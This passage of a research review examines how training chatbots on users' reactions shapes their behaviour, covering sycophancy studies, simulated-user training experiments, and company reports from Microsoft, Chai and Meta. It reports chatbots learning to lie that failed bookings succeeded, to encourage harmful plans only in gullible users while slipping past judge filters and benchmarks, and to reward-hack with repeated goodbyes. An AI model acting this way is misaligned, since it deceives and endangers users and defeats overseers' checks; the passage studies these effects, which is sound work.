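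A further test in *Who's in Charge?* comes closer to measuring the tilt. The team wrote 360 prompts that invite a disempowering answer, generated 32 replies to each with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and used best-of-N selection with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. Selecting from more drafts barely changed the share of disempowering replies, although users' thumbs ratings had suggested a clear preference for them. The reward model therefore did little to discourage these replies, despite being trained to favour honesty. The prompts were artificial and the grading was noisy, so the test could have missed a small tilt. Still, the result suggests that a reward model need not share users' preference for disempowering replies if it also learns from other things.

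### Liking a chatbot and benefiting from it

A single-session experiment records approval before the advice has had any consequences. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' live chats said whether they would use the chatbot again, but nobody checked whether they did. The participants also had no time to find out how the quarrel went after they apologised or refused to. The novelty of a flattering chatbot might also wear off, in which case a one-hour study would exaggerate its appeal.

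Ibrahim and colleagues studied 1,364 people over three weeks. Three groups had 12 sessions with an agreeing, neutral or challenging chatbot, and a fourth used no chatbot. The chatbot groups discussed personal matters on which agreement could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Participants with the agreeing chatbot consistently felt more understood, found their conversations more helpful and felt better afterwards than those with the other two chatbots. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, although the chatbot kept no memory of earlier sessions, and they showed no sign of tiring of it.

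The agreeing chatbot had no detectable effect on emotional wellbeing compared with the other two, though. Its users were slightly less satisfied with their social lives than those of the neutral chatbot (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent about as much time with other people. That difference is small and comes from an exploratory measure, so it needs repeating. But a developer who relied on ratings collected after each session would have chosen the agreeing chatbot, even though wellbeing measured after three weeks gave no reason to prefer it.

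The study provides less evidence about whether people return voluntarily, because it paid participants for each stage and gave them a bonus for completing all 12 sessions. About 84% completed them all, and dropout did not differ significantly between the three chatbots. People will evidently put up with a challenging chatbot when they are paid to, but a company measuring retention needs to know whether they would return without pay.

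In another one-session experiment, with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that those who discussed a conflict with the agreeing chatbot did not blame the other person more than those who used the neutral one, and were no worse at taking that person's perspective. Cheng and colleagues had found that agreement made people feel more in the right, but compared with a chatbot that condemned them. Much of that difference may have come from the condemning chatbot making people more contrite. However, the two teams asked different questions, and people can feel more justified without blaming anyone else more.

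Other trials have varied how much a chatbot behaves like a friend. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk and colleagues adjusted a model's internal activity to make it more or less relationship-seeking, and followed the effects over time. The more relationship-seeking versions showed more humour, simulated emotion and claims of lived experience, and gradually disclosed more about themselves. *Who's in Charge?* reports that neither this work nor a 2025 randomised trial of personal advice from AI by Luettgau and colleagues found any discernible long-term benefit to wellbeing.

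*How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises a four-week trial by Fang and colleagues in which the type of chatbot people were assigned made no significant difference, but those who chose to use theirs more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. Loneliness may have led to heavier use rather than resulted from it. Either way, a company that treats long conversations as approval would mistake some lonely users' heavy use for satisfaction.

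### When people prefer correction

When Ibrahim and colleagues had people choose among an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, 45.4% preferred the neutral or the challenging one. Those who chose the challenging chatbot were more likely than those who chose the agreeing one to say that it gave the most objective advice. A reward model that gives each response one score for all users would tend to follow the majority's preference for agreement.

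The balance may be different again on factual questions. The public reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested favoured correcting the user on most prompts, and people presumably mind correction less when they need a right answer. *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025) studied 24 novices who solved problems with a more sycophantic and a less sycophantic chatbot. One participant praised the less sycophantic version because it "focuses more on the truth and reality". Half complained that other chatbots had given them inconsistent answers in order to always agree, and a few disliked the relentlessly upbeat tone.

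But people can reward correction only if they recognise it. Many of the novices noticed a difference between the two versions and put it down to how they had worded their questions. One gave a chatbot a low score for reliability because it had attributed a fault to overfitting, a common problem in machine learning, and the participant still didn't believe it. An expert might have scored the same answer very differently. This fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture that people who rate answers to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, although one participant is very weak evidence for it.

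Tone also affects how people take correction. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) describes mixed reactions to a chatbot that challenged its users' choices. Some found it playful, but others called it "snarky" or "rude", and one thought it was strange for the chatbot to question their decision not to vote. A thumbs-down from these users could be a complaint about how the chatbot corrected them rather than about being corrected. A reward model would have trouble distinguishing the two, especially if most of the corrections in its data were rude.

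A chatbot may lose much less approval for correcting people if it does so warmly. In the first imagined-dispute experiment in Cheng and colleagues' preprint, agreement raised people's wish to use the chatbot again by 0.83 points when replies were impersonal, but by only about 0.26 points when the same content sounded like a close friend. The advantage in quality shrank from 0.64 to 0.22. However, the change was not statistically significant once the team allowed for the number of outcomes tested. Friendliness also made no detectable difference to how right people felt, so a warm reply that agrees seems just as likely to mislead them.

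### What onlookers reward

In all these studies, people rated replies that were addressed to them, or that they imagined were. But a bot that posts in public gets most of its reactions from people it isn't talking to. A plausible hypothesis is that the person addressed rewards agreement, while onlookers on the same side reward hostility to outsiders. A good deal of evidence supports the first half of this hypothesis, but the best evidence for the second half comes from social media posts written by people.

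Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden, in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media* (2021), found that users shared posts about the opposing political side more often than posts about their own. Brady and colleagues, in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* (2021), found that Twitter users who received more likes and shares for expressing outrage went on to express more of it. This is a human version of training on approval, with likes as the reward, but people also learn from many other things and can care about being fair.

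Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users what they thought of the posts that the platform's ranking had chosen for them. The ranking favoured angry and hostile posts, but users did not prefer the political posts it selected and said these posts made them feel worse about the other side. A bot trained on reactions would learn from the clicks and replies that this hostility drew, even though it was not what users said they wanted to see.

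When Milli and colleagues ranked posts by users' stated preferences, anger and hostility to the other side fell, but the ranking might also show users more posts they already agreed with. Onlookers who give a considered judgment may therefore reward agreement, much as people in private chats do. The choice of signal could matter as much as the choice of audience. Tuning a public bot on comments and shares would push it toward provocation, while tuning it on readers' ratings might push it toward agreeing with whichever side reads it most.

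Agreement and hostility also overlap in politics. Ibrahim and colleagues cite evidence that a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot can make people's political views more extreme. PsyPost describes similar experiments in which people discussed topics such as gun control with agreeable or disagreeable chatbots. If agreement in private chats makes people more partisan, it could also make them more receptive to attacks on the other side, but nobody seems to have followed users from private chats to settings where they would see such attacks.

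Onlookers with no side in a dispute can reward harshness toward the person asking for advice. Almost all the human advice in Cheng and colleagues' general questions came from Reddit, and most of it was the reply with the most votes. Of the replies that took a side, 61% did not endorse the person asking, and some were brutal. One read, "You're not just selfish. You're deluded." This doesn't prove that voters preferred harsh replies to kind ones, because the dataset contains only the winning replies, and most of the available replies may have been critical. But it suggests that a bot trained on votes from such a forum could become both less sycophantic and more insulting.

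These comparisons differ in subject, platform and kind of signal as well as audience, so they cannot isolate the audience's effect. To test it directly, researchers would show the same replies to the person who wrote the message, that person's friends, the friends of whoever the message attacks, and strangers. For the message about the stolen slides, if the hypothesis is right, the writer would favour replies that take their side, and the writer's friends would rate replies higher for showing contempt toward the colleague. Researchers would also need to tell some readers that a bot wrote the replies. In Cheng and colleagues' second imagined-dispute experiment, people rated identical replies higher when they thought a person had written them, and whether they applaud outrage might also depend on who they think wrote it.

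## Training experiments with simulated users and audiences

Ratings show which replies people favour, but not what a chatbot learns from them over many rounds of training. Running that experiment on real people would be expensive, and hard to defend if some of them were trying to give up drugs or gambling. Some researchers have therefore used other language models as the users. That makes the experiment cheap and repeatable, but the researchers decide what the simulated users like.

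### Thumbs from a simulated user

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to a new batch of simulated users. Another copy of Llama usually played the user and rated the replies from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, and ignored the rest. They then adjusted the chatbot's weights with Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which makes the thumbs-up replies more likely and the thumbs-down replies less likely. KTO suits this kind of feedback because it doesn't need two replies to the same message. The adjusted chatbot held the next round of conversations, and the rounds continued until its ratings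 stopped rising. A simpler method that trained only on the best-rated conversations gave similar results, though more slowly and less reliably.

The repetition matters because the chatbot behaved well almost all the time at the start. Each round can only favour replies that the chatbot already writes, but it also changes which replies the chatbot writes in the next round. If every round tripled the odds of a type of reply that began at one in a thousand, that type would make up about 69% of replies after seven rounds. In the experiment, harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and then became more extreme.

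The team built four settings, with about 128,000 opening situations in total. In the therapy conversations, users describe a temptation, such as gambling, theft or violence, and the chatbot learned to give them the approval they wanted. One user, a pharmacist addicted to scratch cards, was thinking of taking medication from work to sell. The trained chatbot called the plan "a clever one" and suggested watching the inventory so that nobody would notice.

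In the booking conversations, the chatbot tries to buy a ticket or reserve a table using a software tool that always returns an error. The user cannot see the error and tends to give a low rating when told about it. The chatbot learned to claim that the booking had gone through, to ask for more details as if nothing had happened, or to question whether the user should book.

The users who ask for advice on actions are unsure whether to do something risky, such as take up smoking or neglect their medication. Another model estimates how likely they are to go ahead after reading the reply. Those who go ahead enjoy it, and their good mood can raise the ratings they give for the rest of the conversation. The chatbot could therefore get higher ratings by changing what the user did, and it learned to leave out the risks. The covariance formula does not account for this influence on users.

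In the political conversations, users preferred answers that fit their ideology, and the chatbot had to infer that ideology from their question. It often agreed with users even before training. After training, it agreed strongly, including with extreme views.

These results are weak evidence of how often real users reward such replies, because the instructions to the simulated raters largely determined which replies they rated highly. For example, the rater for an overspending user was told that this user would like the chatbot to affirm the decision to overspend. The booking chatbot's instructions also pointed out that users would not know about an error unless it mentioned one, which made concealment easy to discover. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for a tool to always fail and for risky choices to always turn out well. A more informative result is that the effects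 of safety training wore off quickly once harmful replies earned higher ratings.

### How the chatbot learned to target 2% of users

In the first therapy experiment, every user was gameable, meaning that harmful replies could lead them to give positive feedback. But many people who confide in a chatbot about an addiction presumably want help to stop, so Williams and colleagues then mixed gameable users with others who gave high ratings when the chatbot discouraged harmful behavior. Before each conversation, the chatbot read notes about the user, supposedly from earlier sessions. These described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as people who made their own decisions.

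Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving everyone else sensible advice. The prompt includes notes about the user, so training can reward encouragement for one kind of user and caution for another. Treating the two groups differently earns the highest average rating, because encouraging everyone would lower ratings from the 98% and cautioning everyone would lower them from the 2%.

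The clue that identifies gameable users need not relate to their character. In a follow-up with equal numbers of both groups, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to use this clue faster than it had learned to use gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the safety-trained model more careful at first, so it took longer to learn that encouragement was rewarded.

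In another version, both groups opened with identical messages, and the chatbot had to tell them apart by what they said next. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and in 20% of those with the others. The chatbot therefore misjudged some users who would have preferred a warning and encouraged them instead.

Such targeting is hard to catch by reading a sample of conversations. If 2% of users are gameable, an auditor who reads 50 random conversations has more than a one-in-three chance of seeing none from a gameable user. Models may also find such targeting harder to learn from real thumbs than from simulated ones. The simulation scored every conversation, whereas the programmers who used Cider Chat rated only 0.6% of turns. At that rate, about 12 turns in 100,000 would carry a rating from a gameable user. A service with hundreds of millions of users would still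 collect many such ratings, but they would be mixed in with ratings left for other reasons.

### Safety data and filters

Williams and colleagues then looked for ways to keep training on user feedback without the harm. They first mixed in examples from two public safety datasets that teach a model to prefer helpful and harmless replies. Harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations fell only slightly, even when they made up 75% of the training data with these examples. This is probably because the safety examples hardly conflict with what the model learns from user feedback. A chatbot can refuse the dangerous requests found in a safety dataset and still encourage a gambler whose notes describe him as easily led.

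The team also had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, judge conversations before the chatbot trained on them. They tried four versions of this filter:

- a general question about whether the chatbot's replies were harmful, with harmful conversations removed;
- the same decision based on a long list of principles, covering matters such as honesty, privacy and medical advice;
- a harm score from 1 to 5, with every conversation above 2 removed;
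- the general question again, but with harmful conversations kept as thumbs-down examples.

The filters often reduced harm, but none worked best in every setting, and the benefits of the stricter score and the thumbs-down examples were not additive. In the booking conversations, filtering stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. Instead, it learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This may be worse for users in one respect, because those who give up the trip may never learn that the tool failed, while those falsely told they have a ticket will find out at the airport.

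The judge missed this steering even though the error was visible to it and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception. It also missed much of the harmful advice on risky actions. In the therapy and political conversations, it removed most of the plainly harmful examples, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones that remained. The highest-rated conversations that pass a judge may be the ones closest to what it forbids, and several rounds of training can push a chatbot further in that direction. A stronger judge would probably catch more of the steering, but it would still need a cutoff for borderline conversations.

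### Why the benchmarks hardly moved

To see whether standard tests would expose a chatbot like this, Williams and colleagues ran two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper. One measures how accuracy on 1,070 quiz questions changes when the user suggests an answer. The other measures whether feedback on 210 arguments, poems and mathematical solutions becomes kinder when users say that they like the piece or wrote it. A third test measures how often the model completes an unfinished sentence with something toxic.

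Test scores often stayed the same even when every user in training was gameable. When only 2% were, the therapy chatbot's scores matched the original model's. Adding safety data to the training made the models look less harmful on the tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations.

The tests contain little that would trigger what the chatbot had learned. A chatbot can encourage a gambler and still answer quiz questions correctly, and a toxicity test doesn't detect the encouragement because its tone is friendly. The test questions also don't come with notes about a gullible user. But the chatbot trained to give advice on actions also lied consistently about bookings, which it had not been trained on, so the learned behaviour extended beyond the exact situations used in training. A test of realistic requests with something at stake might therefore have caught it.

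Reading the chatbot's reasoning would not have been a simple fix either. Williams and colleagues asked a therapy chatbot to write out its reasons before replying. It almost always justified harmful encouragement as good for the user, and it sometimes recommended manipulating users for the same reason. But the chatbot was repeatedly instructed to explain its motives, and written reasoning may not reflect how a model arrives at a reply, so these passages are weak evidence that it was following a plan.

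### Evidence from larger and newer models

An eight-billion-parameter model from 2024 is small and old by current standards. Williams and colleagues saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so a modest increase in size does not prevent it. They also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback produced models that could persuade human evaluators that wrong answers were right. That makes the simulated results more believable, at least for milder kinds of deception.

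The evidence from stronger models is less direct. *Who's in Charge?* found little change in harmful replies when selecting among Claude Sonnet 4.5's drafts, but selection does not change the chatbot's weights. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, in longer conversations. They were often sycophantic and rarely cold, and an instruction to put accuracy first reduced sycophancy in all eight. Current models are therefore still sycophantic, but tests of finished models cannot show how much of this came from training on approval.

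A more capable chatbot might recognise a gameable user from fewer clues, but its safety training might also take longer to wear off. It is hard to tell from the experiments so far which effect would be larger.

### Likes from twenty simulated onlookers

The simulated users in these experiments rated replies addressed to them. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to write for an audience instead. They used Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, open models about the same size as Williams and colleagues' chatbot. The models wrote sales pitches from product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. For the posts, El and Zou instructed the models to get as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts.

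For each of 1,024 items, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people each chose the one they would buy, vote for or like. GPT-4o-mini played all 20 from short character sketches. El and Zou print two of the sketches, both of film characters (Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*). One training method taught the model to imitate the version the majority chose. The other, called text feedback, also taught it to predict what each simulated person had said about the two versions. Both methods made one pass through the data.

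GPT-4o then checked the messages each model wrote for another 1,024 items. The table shows the share of messages with each fault before and after training.

| Fault | Qwen before | Qwen, imitating winners | Qwen, text feedback | Llama before | Llama, imitating winners | Llama, text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
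| Populism in elections | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Disinformation in elections | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement on social media | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

The best-known result is that a 7.5% gain in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation. The disinformation figure is for Qwen, whose share of posts containing disinformation nearly tripled from 1.66% to 4.79% (from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49). More than 95% of its posts still passed the disinformation check. Llama's disinformation fell from 7.78% to 5.53% over the same training, although its posts also became more popular with the audience.

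The 7.5% is what El and Zou call an excess win rate, the share of contests won beyond the 50% expected if the two models were evenly matched. The simulated users preferred the trained Qwen model's post to the original model's 57.5% of the time. The figure is not an increase in reading time or comments.

For the election experiment, the abstract reports a 4.9% gain in vote share alongside 12.5% more populist rhetoric, but the two figures come from different models. Llama with text feedback made the gain in votes, and its populist rhetoric rose by about two points. The 12.5% is from the Qwen model that imitated winners, whose populist rhetoric rose from 26.69% to 30.01% while its vote share rose only 2.4 points. A commenter on Language Log's *Moloch's bargain* mocked the "spurious precision" of such percentages, and the complaint has some merit.

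El and Zou ran each check three times, which shows how consistent GPT-4o's grading was but not how much the results would vary if they trained the models again. A second set of experiments, which replaced the character sketches with an age, sex, education level, income and urban or rural home, gives some idea of the noise. The untrained models had not been trained on feedback from either audience, so their scores should have been about the same in both sets. But Qwen's rate of disinformation on social media was 1.66% in one and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%. Llama's apparent improvement after training is only slightly larger than the 1.92-point gap between its two untrained scores.

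Populism rose in both models, with both training methods and for both audiences, making it the most consistent result relevant to provocation. Misrepresentation in sales also rose every time. With the second audience, however, disinformation in elections did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe acts fell slightly. On social media, disinformation rose in the Qwen model with text feedback and fell in the other three trained models.

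The faults are also narrower than their names suggest. The disinformation check flagged numbers that were missing from the source article. In one example, the article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing and the post gave 80. That is a serious error in news of an attack, but the check would have missed an invented quotation or motive. The populism check flagged charged phrases such as "take back" or "the system is broken". One trained model wrote of "the radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution", which could well provoke readers on the left, but a line about a broken system may provoke nobody. El and Zou did not measure audience anger or hostility, so their results support a modest drift toward divisive language, which is only part of provocation.

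El and Zou used human judges only for the sales task. They showed 38 people pairs of descriptions for 49 products, one by the original Llama and one by the version trained with text feedback. People preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 choices, or 56.2%, very close to the 55.9% from the simulated shoppers. This is good evidence that a simulated audience can predict which sales pitch people will like. But the judges didn't check the pitches against the facts, so they would have had trouble penalising one that called a watch case silicone when the original product description didn't mention silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can draw on outside knowledge and might punish invented details that a simulated audience accepts. They also didn't test whether human readers of political statements and news posts would choose as the film characters did.

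### Comparing private ratings with public votes

The drift in the therapy conversations was far larger than anything in El and Zou's table, but the experiments differed in too many ways to show that private approval is more dangerous than public approval. Williams and colleagues told their raters to reward harmful encouragement, while El and Zou only gave theirs a character to play and a choice between drafts. Williams and colleagues also retrained over many rounds. A single round of imitating the preferred draft of two can at most roughly double the rate of a rare fault, even if the faulty draft always wins. Qwen's disinformation rate nearly tripled, which exceeds that limit, so either its starting rate was low by chance or training had changed its style more broadly, perhaps toward using more numbers.

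The audience does account for one difference. A chatbot in a private conversation can adapt to the person who will rate it, and a single susceptible user is enough to reward a harmful reply. El and Zou's models had to win a majority of 20 people with the same message, so they had little to gain from targeting a gullible minority and more to gain from language with broad appeal. El and Zou suggest that this is why populism and exaggerated marketing rose with both audiences. On a real network, though, a post can succeed with a small, devoted following even if other readers dislike it.

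### Training for warmth

Training on approval could also increase agreement indirectly, if people reward warmth and warmer chatbots agree more often. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested the link between warmth and agreement without any user ratings.

Researchers took 1,617 real conversations with ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in a warmer style while keeping their content. They then trained five models, ranging from an eight-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the new replies. They tested the models on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the study (2026), most models correctly reject the claim that coughing prevents a heart attack, but a warmer one might call coughing "an interesting response".

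The original models made errors on 4% to 35% of questions, depending on the model and test. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average. The average rise on each of the four tests was between 4.9 and 8.6 points, so the abstract's range of 10 to 30 points must come from particular models and conditions.

When users added a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models made 11 points more errors than the originals. The gap was already 6.8 points on the plain questions, so only about four points reflect extra agreement with the user, and the rest is a more general loss of accuracy. The gap grew to 11.9 points when users said they were sad, while anger and happiness made no significant difference. It narrowed to 5.2 points when users expressed admiration for the chatbot, which is surprising if warmth mainly leads a model to please people.

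Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any further training would cause the same damage. They trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style, and these models' error rates ranged from 13 percentage points lower than the originals' to 3 points higher. Most of the warm models kept their scores on general knowledge and mathematics, and all the warm models refused harmful requests about as often as before. Telling the original models to be warm, without retraining them, caused smaller and less consistent losses in accuracy.

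Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, argue that the comparison lacked a version that kept the original tone. They rebuilt the dataset with almost ten times as many conversations and trained three small models on the original replies, on warm rewrites, and on rewrites whose tone depended on the subject. Training on the original replies lowered accuracy on the test of common misconceptions by 3 to 9 points, and training on the warm ones lowered it by 2 to 9, so warmth did not add to the loss here. They attribute the loss to the mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual questions.

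Their objection is strong for factual accuracy but weaker for sycophancy. Before any training, their models already chose the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time on the test they used, so warmth had little room to increase sycophancy. Some of their own results also support Ibrahim and colleagues. Training on warm replies from a smaller dataset that matched the test subjects left accuracy on misconceptions unchanged in two models and lowered it by 2 points in the third, but it lowered scores by 9 to 23 points on a test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure. Training on replies with a tone suited to each subject lowered those scores less in two models and raised them in the third. Warmth on every subject may therefore make a model more likely to contradict its beliefs under pressure, even when its factual accuracy barely changes.

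The results from the cold control and the unchanged control could both be right. GPT-4o's cold rewriting may have made the old ChatGPT replies clearer, which would offset any damage from training on them. The teams also used different amounts of data and mostly different models. Cheung and Yang (2026), in *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, found that warmth training made models easier to trick into harmful answers, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues had found no change in refusals. Cheung and Yang suspect that the training conversations may matter more than empathy itself, and they pair disagreeable users with warm replies that calm the conversation.

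None of these rewriting experiments used approval as a reward, so they show only what else might change if training on approval made models warmer. Shi and colleagues came closer by using reinforcement learning to reward models for empathy, with additional terms for response quality and length, but an empathy score is not the same as a user's approval.

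## Company reports of training on real users' reactions

Companies that train chatbots on real users' reactions seldom publish their findings. Most existing accounts come from the companies' own staff, who mainly wanted to know whether engagement rose and who chose what else to measure.

### Longer conversations at Microsoft and Chai

Well before ChatGPT, developers judged chatbots by how long people talked to them. In 2014 Microsoft launched a companion chatbot in China called XiaoIce, with the persona of an 18-year-old girl. In *The Design and Implementation of XiaoIce, an Empathetic Social Chatbot*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2018) measured its success by the average number of turns per session. That average rose from 5 for the first version to 23 by 2018, compared with 9 in conversations between people.

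Zhou and colleagues knew that a chatbot can easily raise this number with replies such as "I don't understand, what do you mean?", which often draw another message. People soon stop talking to a chatbot that keeps saying this, so the team averaged the number over one to six months, long enough for bored users to leave. The long average doesn't guard against habits that users enjoy, such as flattery, which could keep people talking for months. In one sample conversation, a user says that a woman has turned him down, and XiaoIce replies, "You're smart, cute and handsome, why not you?"

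We cannot tell from XiaoIce whether selecting for long conversations changed the chatbot's behaviour. Its team designed the persona and added features such as voice calls and image recognition over time, so the number of turns could have risen for many reasons. The team did see a danger in very long conversations. One exchange of text messages lasted more than 29 hours, and the team limited sessions to 30 minutes to make people take breaks. They also warned that users might become addicted to a companion whose personality no human could match.

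Chai's developers used conversation length both to train a reward model and to measure success. Irvine and colleagues started with GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters, and tuned it on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it dull. Their reward models were versions of GPT-2, the smallest of which had 124 million parameters. The team trained them on up to 24 million records of what users did after a reply, then used them for best-of-N selection, usually with four drafts.

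This worked well at lengthening conversations. Each tenfold increase in the reward model's training data added about 11 percentage points to the gain. Using sixteen drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by roughly another 14% but took four times as much computation.

The paper's abstract gives an increase in conversation length of up to 70%, "which translates to" a rise of more than 30% in retention. But the largest increase in the results is 54%, and part of that came from switching to a differently tuned GPT-J. The reward model alone added 37% in that test and 51% in another. The 70% may come from a different draft, since the paper still has "X%" in place of one of its results.

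The retention figure comes from a separate thirty-day test, in which conversations lengthened far less. The table shows the change relative to a chatbot with no reward model.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention at day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user does not regenerate the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

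The retention gains have a margin of error of about 4.5 points. They are relative increases, and the paper doesn't give the baseline rate. If 10% of new users normally came back on the thirtieth day, the best reward model would have raised this to 13%.

The version that lengthened conversations most brought back the fewest extra users. Some of the extra messages may have come from users whom the chatbot had misunderstood, and a reward model that also learned from the regenerate button would be better at detecting replies that misunderstood the user. The results for star ratings also suggest that avoiding bad replies mattered more than finding the very best. Reward models trained to predict at least two or three stars lengthened conversations by 9 to 10%, while one trained to predict four stars lengthened them by only about 1%, which could be chance.

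Irvine and colleagues did not measure whether the content of the chatbot's replies changed, for example by counting compliments, agreement, hostility or pleas to stay. Readers therefore cannot tell from the paper whether the longer conversations came from better stories or from more flattery. The team released the anonymised conversations they trained on, which would let other researchers check whether flattering replies drew more messages.

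Their measure also excludes every conversation of more than 100 messages, where a strong attachment would be easiest to see. On one day in October 2022, half of Chai's conversations ended within ten messages, but 1.2% of them, or about 6,400, went past 500. The team excluded the long conversations because a few enormous ones can greatly change an average. This makes statistical sense, but the reported gains therefore don't cover the heaviest use.

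### Hearts at Meta

Meta's experiment with heart reactions gives much more detail about how the chatbot changed. Han and colleagues trained three versions of the company's assistant that differed only in the weight placed on predicted hearts in training.

The team had already used the reward model behind these predictions to score ten earlier versions of the assistant on the same 10,000 prompts. The versions' average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the number of hearts they had earned in A/B tests. The team could therefore forecast before a release whether hearts would rise or fall. They suggest blocking releases that are forecast to lose hearts, alongside checks on factuality, helpfulness and safety. This rule would push the assistant somewhat towards earning hearts even if Meta never trained it on them.

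In the A/B test of the three new versions, each version answered at least a million prompts. The table combines the results with those from the team's pre-release tests.

| Weight on hearts | Hearts per million replies | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Wrongful refusals | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1.53 | 11.4% | 14.9% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 1,097 | 1.46 | 12.8% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
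| 0.3 | 1,280 | 1.28 | 12.7% | 14.6% | 2.8% |

Hearts rose by 9.7% at the lower weight and by 28% at the higher one. Because hearts are so rare, even the larger gain is only 280 more per million replies. The smaller gain is also uncertain, with a range in the paper of about 7 to 187 extra hearts per million. That range assumes every reply is independent, but one user can leave many hearts, so the true range is probably wider. The 9.7% gain could therefore be due to chance, which is much less likely for the 28% gain.

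Han and colleagues report a 4% loss of helpfulness at the lower weight and a 16% loss at the higher one. These percentages mean little, because the zero point of a reward score is arbitrary. But the helpfulness model uses the Bradley–Terry formula, so differences between its scores can be converted into odds. By that rough conversion, the loss is noticeable but not severe, since the version trained without hearts would beat the lower-weight version in about 52% of comparisons and the higher-weight version in about 56%.

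The team found that hearts and helpfulness tended to rise together, so people were not necessarily putting hearts on unhelpful replies. Hearts and safety were negatively correlated. The team suggests that training can change a model only so much, so putting more weight on hearts leaves less room to improve anything else. Safety violations rose by more than one percentage point in both versions, but no further at the higher weight. The paper gives no margin of error for these violations. Its introduction nonetheless reports the gain in hearts as coming "while maintaining helpfulness and safety".

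Replies changed most visibly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks. A separate sentiment classifier also rated them as more positive. Their length barely changed. When a user thanked the assistant, a typical reply from the version without hearts wished them a wonderful rest of the day. A reply with a higher predicted chance of a heart wished them "a blessed day filled with joy, love, and positivity".

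The largest gains in hearts came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where tone can be much of what the user wants. Expressions of joy and love are presumably less useful to someone who wants a tax rule explained.

The training also taught the assistant to say goodbye. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have received a heart. The assistant could therefore raise its reward by imitating these farewells, even if the conversation had been unpleasant or had not yet begun. One high-scoring reply to a user's greeting was "It was nice chatting with you." When another user typed several lines of gibberish, the higher-weight version said goodbye after each one. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, and they saw the repetition only at the higher weight.

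Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Many of the lost questions were probably offers of further help, which few people would miss. But when one user said their day was going badly, the reply with the higher predicted chance of a heart left out the question "What's on your mind?" and listed support resources instead. The user whose colleague presented their slides might need a question like that to see another side of the story.

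Chai's simplest rule, by contrast, counted the last reply in every conversation as a failure, so it would have penalized these goodbyes however warm they were. Training on hearts teaches a chatbot to end the conversation kindly, while training on continued messages rewards it for preventing the farewell, a tactic some companion apps use. Whether training on approval leads to intimacy-seeking may therefore depend heavily on when in a conversation people tend to give approval.

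Han and colleagues did not test whether the new versions agreed with more false claims or praised people more than they deserved. Their reward model was poor at assessing factual accuracy, so training relied on the helpfulness reward to discourage pleasant falsehoods. The paper also does not report whether people returned more often to the versions trained on hearts. Its published examples show no sign that hearts encouraged anger, and one of the highest-scoring replies urged a user to leave "the thug life" behind.

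### What Meta did next

A second Meta team decided against training directly on users' reactions. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the characters that people can create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The main reward came from trained annotators, who chose the more engaging of two replies. The team also built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or send another message within ten minutes, but found them "unsuitable for direct optimization" by reinforcement learning.

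They give several reasons:

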